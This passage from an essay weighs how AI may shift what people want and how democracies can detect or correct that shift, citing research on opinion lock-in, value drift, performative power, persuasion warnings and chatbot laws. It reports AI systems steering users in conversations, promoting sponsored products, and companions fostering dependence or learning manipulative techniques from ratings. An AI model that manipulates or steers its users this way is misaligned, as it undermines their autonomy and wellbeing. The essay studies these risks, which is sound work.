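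Some people's answers changed more systematically. Many of them gradually came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. Their earlier answers deserve more weight if they were getting tired, but their later ones do if they were working out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which was happening. Elections and sales records also show only choices, so they have the same limitation.

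### Who should decide?

To apply any of these tests to a real vote, somebody would have to declare that certain citizens don't really want what they voted for. That is severe paternalism, because it overrules people about what they themselves want. It also has a bad history. Between the world wars, the French Senate repeatedly refused to give women the vote, partly because many republicans believed women would vote as their priests told them.

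The officials judging these preferences would be as open to AI's influence as the voters, because they use it too. A government that could set aside "manufactured" votes would also soon apply that label to votes for its opponents. And it would be unfair to examine only the 15 people who changed sides. The 45 who still oppose the proposal may have got their views from a newspaper that makes money from alarming parents, and nobody has asked where the original 40 supporters got theirs.

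Leaving people alone isn't neutral, since a company that trains AI on engagement has already chosen which of their preferences to serve. But this doesn't justify going as far as overruling voters, because a state that discards their ballots takes away their means of objecting, while a company can only tempt them.

Another reply is that people sometimes ask for limits on themselves. Gamblers put their own names on lists that bar them from casinos, and Alice asked her assistant to refuse her. Holding someone to her own request isn't ordinary paternalism, although the later Alice may feel that a stranger is giving her orders. This reply applies only to people who foresaw the problem.

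In the example, the best reply is that the proposal is about teenagers. Even strong opponents of paternalism usually make an exception for children, and a law that protects someone else's child doesn't restrict how an adult spends her evenings. The fond users' satisfaction with their own companions was never very good evidence about what is good for a 14-year-old.

Democracies deal with improper influence mostly by restricting the people who exert it. A secret ballot stops an employer from checking how his workers voted, and no official has to work out which of them he intimidated. A cooling-off period lets a customer cancel a doorstep sale without proving that the salesman manipulated her. Neither rule requires anyone to identify a citizen's real wishes. But a cooling-off period works because the salesman's influence fades within days, whereas a user who is fond of an AI may be just as fond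 of it two weeks later.

Legislators who restrict companies still need some view of which influences are improper. They can use the tests to form that view without applying them to individual voters. For example, if most people would object to a training method once they understood it, that is a reason to restrict the method, and every ballot still counts. The fond users can vote against the restriction, and they will win if enough people agree with them.

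The original majority of 60 could try to prevent that by making its rules hard to repeal, as Parfit's Russian did with his estates. Constitutions do this for basic rights. Such rules would protect the public against slow corruption, but they would also bind the learners and reconsiderers, who had good reasons to change their minds.

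## What could detect or correct a shift in what people want?

Some correction happens without planning. Higher electricity bills annoy people however much they like AI, and in November 2026 American voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local contests. The spread of AI hasn't stopped people from opposing the companies that build it. A change in what users want is harder to correct this way because it produces nothing as noticeable as a higher bill. Researchers have tools that could detect such a change, but most work best if researchers start before nearly everyone uses AI. Current laws deal mainly with deception and emergencies.

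### Forty votes against data centers

Data centers house the computers that run AI models, video streaming, social media and most other online services. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures against data centers on November 3, including 5 full bans, 12 partial bans and 3 six-month moratoriums. Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have helped or expressed support for data centers. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Nine of the 40 results were nonbinding.

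People mostly objected to harms they could see. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports anger over utility bills and water and air pollution. An organizer canvassing in northern Florida said utility bills and data centers came up almost every time. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds concerns about local control and the speed of construction. In Monterey Park, California, supporters presented a citywide ban as a way to protect air, drinking water and electricity rates, and it passed by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* (Fox Business).

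The places that voted weren't typical, since citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures. But the opposition extends well beyond them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities opposed data centers in their own community. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) cited a poll in which 44% of Americans said they would welcome one nearby. Concern about AI in general has also grown. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about it rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, while chatbots became common.

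All this is good evidence against the broadest version of the argument, in which people who use AI come to support whatever its makers want. It is much weaker evidence against narrower changes in what people want. A town that bans data centers doesn't lose access to chatbots, because the computers can run somewhere else, so someone with an AI companion could vote for the ban and keep the companion. A vote to limit companions would be a better test, because users would have to give something up.

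The results also don't show how people would have voted if AI had never influenced anyone. Mahoney reports that 77% of voters rejected data center development, but without any AI influence the figure might have been the same or, for example, 85%.

### Checks that nobody has to plan

Besides harms that people feel whatever their opinions, preference shaping faces at least three other obstacles that already exist.

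| Check | Why it works | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Harms people feel whatever their opinions | A power bill or a lost job hurts AI's fans as well as its critics | People may not blame the product |
| Rival influences | Families, churches and sports clubs want people's time too | They may rely on the same AI systems for advice |
| People who use little AI | They can see changes in their friends and object | There may be fewer of them every year |
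| Public resistance | Organizers can turn scattered complaints into votes | People have to feel that they have lost something |

Whether people correct a harm depends partly on what they blame for it. Suppose an AI companion gradually makes a man less interested in his friends, and he ends up lonely. He feels the loneliness whatever he thinks of chatbots. But if he blames it on his friends being busy, he may spend more time with the chatbot. The harm then increases demand for the product that caused it, which doesn't happen when data centers raise people's power bills.

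Disapproval from people who use little AI is also a check on shifts in what people want, at least while most people find it odd to date a chatbot. Kulveit and colleagues point out that some people already have a personal interest in reducing the stigma around romantic relationships with AI. More people will have that interest as these relationships become more common.

### What happens if everyone asks the same adviser?

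Rivals and light users help only if they know or want something different. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how AI could remove those differences. In the model, many people estimate the same quantity and consult the same AI. Each person keeps making her own observations, which contain random errors. The AI combines everyone's current views and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, but it already includes her own view, so she counts that view twice. The AI then picks up her added confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

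Let $N-1$ be the number of people, $\lambda_1$ the weight the AI gives to each person's view, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the AI's. The group has no chance of settling on the right answer if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

At or below 1, it is certain to get there eventually. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to exceed this threshold, so people can discount the AI's evidence by almost 90% and still go wrong. They keep making good observations, but their shared confidence grows so fast that the observations stop mattering. The condition may not hold for millions of users, because people tend to give less weight to each member of a larger group.

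Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and had them consult an "expert" that was the same model summarizing their opinions. The topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four topics, opinions started out varied and ended up bunched near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but the simulated people were copies of one model instructed to trust the expert.

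The real-world evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed a year of conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models on a free website, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what users wrote. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the heaviest users, version changes were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers aren't sure what caused the drops, and what people type into a chatbot is an imperfect record of what they think.

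The model is about questions that have a right answer, and many questions about what to want don't have one. Loss of variety would matter for those questions too, because fewer people would be able to notice a change in everyone else.

### Assistants that hold people to old values

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, model values directly and find a different problem. An assistant that learns what someone wants and keeps serving it may stop her from changing when she should. In their July 2026 model, each user has values $V$, her assistant has an estimate $M$ of them, and $E$ stands for the values that would serve her best in her present circumstances. Leaving out the influence of friends and random exploration, the values develop as

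$$\dot V = \alpha(M-V) + w(E-V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V-M)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the assistant's influence on her, $w$ is how fast she learns from experience, and $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant updates its estimate. If circumstances change at a steady rate, her values end up behind them by this many steps:

$$\frac{1}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

The table uses the paper's standard value of 0.05 for $w$.

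| Assistant's influence ($\alpha$) | Speed of updating ($\lambda$) | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

In a second version of the model, the assistant can filter what the user learns about the world. If half of that information comes through the assistant, the 40 steps in the second row become 90.

Users in the model don't leave because they decide how much to use the assistant by how well it matches their values, not by how well the assistant or their values fit the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". In one simulation, circumstances changed suddenly. Users under weak influence recovered quickly, while those under strong influence stayed stuck and kept using their assistants heavily. If laws and customs also follow public opinion, they too will adapt more slowly when users are slow to change.

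The model also covers assistants that partly follow values chosen by their developer. Suppose two communities have no contact with each other and would naturally settle at +1 and −1 on some question. If their assistants give the developer's neutral position as much weight as the user's own values, then with $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ at 0.1 the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5. A few widely used systems could therefore weaken rival influences even if nobody is trying to persuade anyone.

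Tomašev and colleagues present simulations and proofs, not data about people. They assume that people should base their values on present circumstances, but concede that an assistant that held people to older values might protect them if society were turning against human rights. In their model, the public's values change too little, so people would be slow to object to a new harm but wouldn't necessarily come to favor the companies responsible for it.

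### Holdouts and long surveys

The most direct way to estimate a no-AI baseline is a long-term holdout, in which a company keeps a random group of users off a feature for months or years. Twitter did this when it introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, leaving about 1% of users on the chronological feed. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues later used that group to measure which politicians the algorithm favored. Surveys of the same users could also have tested whether the algorithm had changed what people wanted.

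A holdout runs long enough to catch slow changes, but like a short trial, it is limited because both groups live in the same society. People can also get around it, for example by using Gemini when OpenAI keeps them off a new version of ChatGPT.

Researchers without access to a company's users can survey the same people every year. They would need to record how much AI each person uses and ask about trade-offs, such as whether they would rather spend an evening with friends or with a chatbot. If people who start using AI companions lose interest in their friends only afterwards, the companions become a likelier cause. But something else, such as a divorce, could still have led to both. Qiu and colleagues suggest a stronger design that outsiders could run, in which a browser extension randomly alters chatbots' answers.

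Conversation logs can also provide an early sign of a shift. In the chats analyzed in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the chatbot tried to steer the user in about 43% of turns. Users followed in 18.3% of all turns and didn't in 24.6%, and both the attempts and the successes became more common over time. Users can follow a suggestion without wanting anything new, but if they followed suggestions much more often after an update, researchers would know to examine that update.

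### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a company could steer its users, whether or not it has tried. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, it is

$$P = \max_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[d(z_u,\, z_u^f)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of users, and $z_u$ is something researchers measure about user $u$, such as how many evenings a week she spends with friends. $z_u^f$ is what that measurement would be if the company took action $f$, for example by changing how its chatbot replies, and $d$ is the size of the difference between the two. The formula averages this difference over all users and takes the largest average that any available action could produce.

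Suppose an AI companion company could release either of two updates. One would change the number of evenings users spend with friends each week by 0.2 on average, and the other by 0.5. The company's performative power is 0.5, even if it releases neither. A researcher who tested only the weaker update would still learn that the power is at least 0.2, without knowing the company's aims or its market. Changes in opposite directions don't cancel out in this measure. If an update gave half the users an extra evening a week with friends and took one from the other half, the net change would be zero but the power would be 1.

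Hardt and colleagues show that a company with little of this power can't gain much by steering people instead of just predicting them. In their model, personalization increases the power and competition reduces it. Two companies that sell perfect substitutes may have none, because users can leave either one. Competition protects users of AI companions less if every maker lengthens conversations in the same way. Each maker then has little power alone, but users who switch don't escape the influence. A regulator would have to measure what happens when the whole industry changes.

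Hardt and colleagues mainly consider behavior, such as viewing time. Researchers could instead use people's answers to questions about their preferences, and wait a year before asking. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), researchers can use the measure both to judge what a platform could do and to estimate the effect of what it has already done.

### When nearly everyone uses AI

All these methods get harder as AI spreads. People who still avoid it when 98% of the population uses it will be unusual in other ways, perhaps more religious or much older, so they can't stand in for everyone else. They will also have friends, teachers and doctors who use it.

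Companies could compare different versions of a product, but this would miss any effect the versions share. Suppose one version of an AI companion raises users' preference for chatbots over friends by 5 points and another raises it by 8. A trial comparing the two would show the 3-point difference but not the 5-point increase they have in common.

The best remedy is to collect information early. A survey of 12-year-olds who haven't yet used an AI companion will still be useful in 2040, and nobody can go back and run it later. Companies can also release new features at random times in different towns, so that researchers can briefly make a fair comparison between towns with and without them. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how common and how deep relationships between people and AI become, but they admit that many of society's systems have no outside reference point to measure against.

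### A warning before the conversation

If people could learn to resist influence, protecting them might not require measuring what they want. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested brief AI education in two experiments. In total, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds about a political topic. Some first read a few sentences explaining that AI models can sound confident, that someone may have instructed them to persuade people, and that they may present only one side.

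The warning cut the change in people's attitudes by about 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for added no detectable benefit. The warning also didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally, so people hadn't just stopped believing chatbots altogether.

Simpler labels have done worse. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. With an ordinary search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot promoted the sponsored books. Adding a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference. Perhaps a warning has to explain how the influence works, or perhaps people are more on guard about politics than about books.

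Orchinik and Rand measured the effect right after a single conversation, so we don't know whether a warning would still work in the hundredth. The warning also tells people to watch for someone's hidden motive. But an AI companion may make its user fonder of it as a side effect of training, with no hidden motive behind it. A user who looks for one will then reasonably conclude that nothing is wrong.

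### What the laws cover

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is the broadest ban on manipulation by AI. To show that a company broke it, a regulator has to establish that:

1. the AI system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. their aim or effect was to distort people's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
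3. someone therefore took a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
4. the decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The word "effect" means that the company needn't have intended the distortion. The European Commission's guidelines add that the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training, which might include the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on thumbs-up ratings. But a companion that is just pleasant to talk to probably uses none of the listed techniques. The third point also requires knowing what a particular person would have decided without the AI, and there may be no single decision to examine if she came to prefer the chatbot gradually over many evenings.

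Laws on companion chatbots don't require that kind of proof, since they tell companies what to build.

| Law | Main duties | Does it address slow, unintended change? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, in force since November 2025 | Remind users at the start, and every three hours in long sessions, that they aren't talking to a human; respond to signs of suicide or self-harm | Hardly |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled; respond to suicidal thoughts; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | A little, for minors |
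| China's draft rules of December 2025 | Don't design for addiction or to replace social contact; assess users' dependence and intervene; prompt a break after two hours; let users leave easily | Yes, in part |

A reminder that a chatbot isn't human corrects a false belief, but the woman who renews her companion subscription every month has always known it isn't human, so she has no false belief to correct.

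An early version of the California bill came closer to addressing the problem. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, and to avoid encouraging more use. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. Of these texts, only the Chinese draft would make companies look for dependence as it develops, whatever caused it. But companies can do that only by monitoring their users' emotions, and in China they would do so under a government that already controls much of what people may say.

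### Who watches the state?

Kulveit and colleagues object to this sort of remedy in general because using one part of society to correct another may just shift the burden onto the part that was still working. If a government protects citizens from harmful cultural changes, it gains power over how they understand the world, including how they see the government, and critics then find it harder to hold the government to account. If citizens respond by taking more direct control of the government, any harmful change in what they want reaches the law sooner. In the thermostat model, a more responsive legislature follows $P^*$ more closely, no matter who has moved it.

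A government can reduce the first danger by regulating products instead of opinions. For example, it could ban companies from training AI companions to prolong conversations. This ban would give officials no say over what the companions discuss, and it would override a company's design choice rather than a citizen's vote.

It also helps if universities or an independent statistics office run the holdouts and publish the results, because opponents of the government could then use them as easily as its supporters. A ministry that kept the results to itself would gain the advantage that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Independence makes capture less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the researchers running the holdouts would probably use AI too.

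The danger from more responsive democracy is harder to guard against. Waiting periods and second votes protect the law against short-lived enthusiasm, but a shift in what people want that takes ten years will outlast both. Legislatures could instead review the rules on AI companions every few years and require lawmakers to see evidence from people outside the products' influence before voting. Voters would still decide, and they might read the evidence and accept the shift anyway.

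Kulveit and colleagues say only that such remedies can backfire, and their example of the tobacco industry suggests that this isn't inevitable. Many of the voters who might have objected to the industry's campaign were smokers, yet democracies still restricted advertising and banned smoking in workplaces, without gaining much control over what their citizens thought. But this took a long time, and they had lung cancer statistics that even people who were happy to smoke could understand, whereas nobody has comparable figures for how AI companions affect friendships over ten years.
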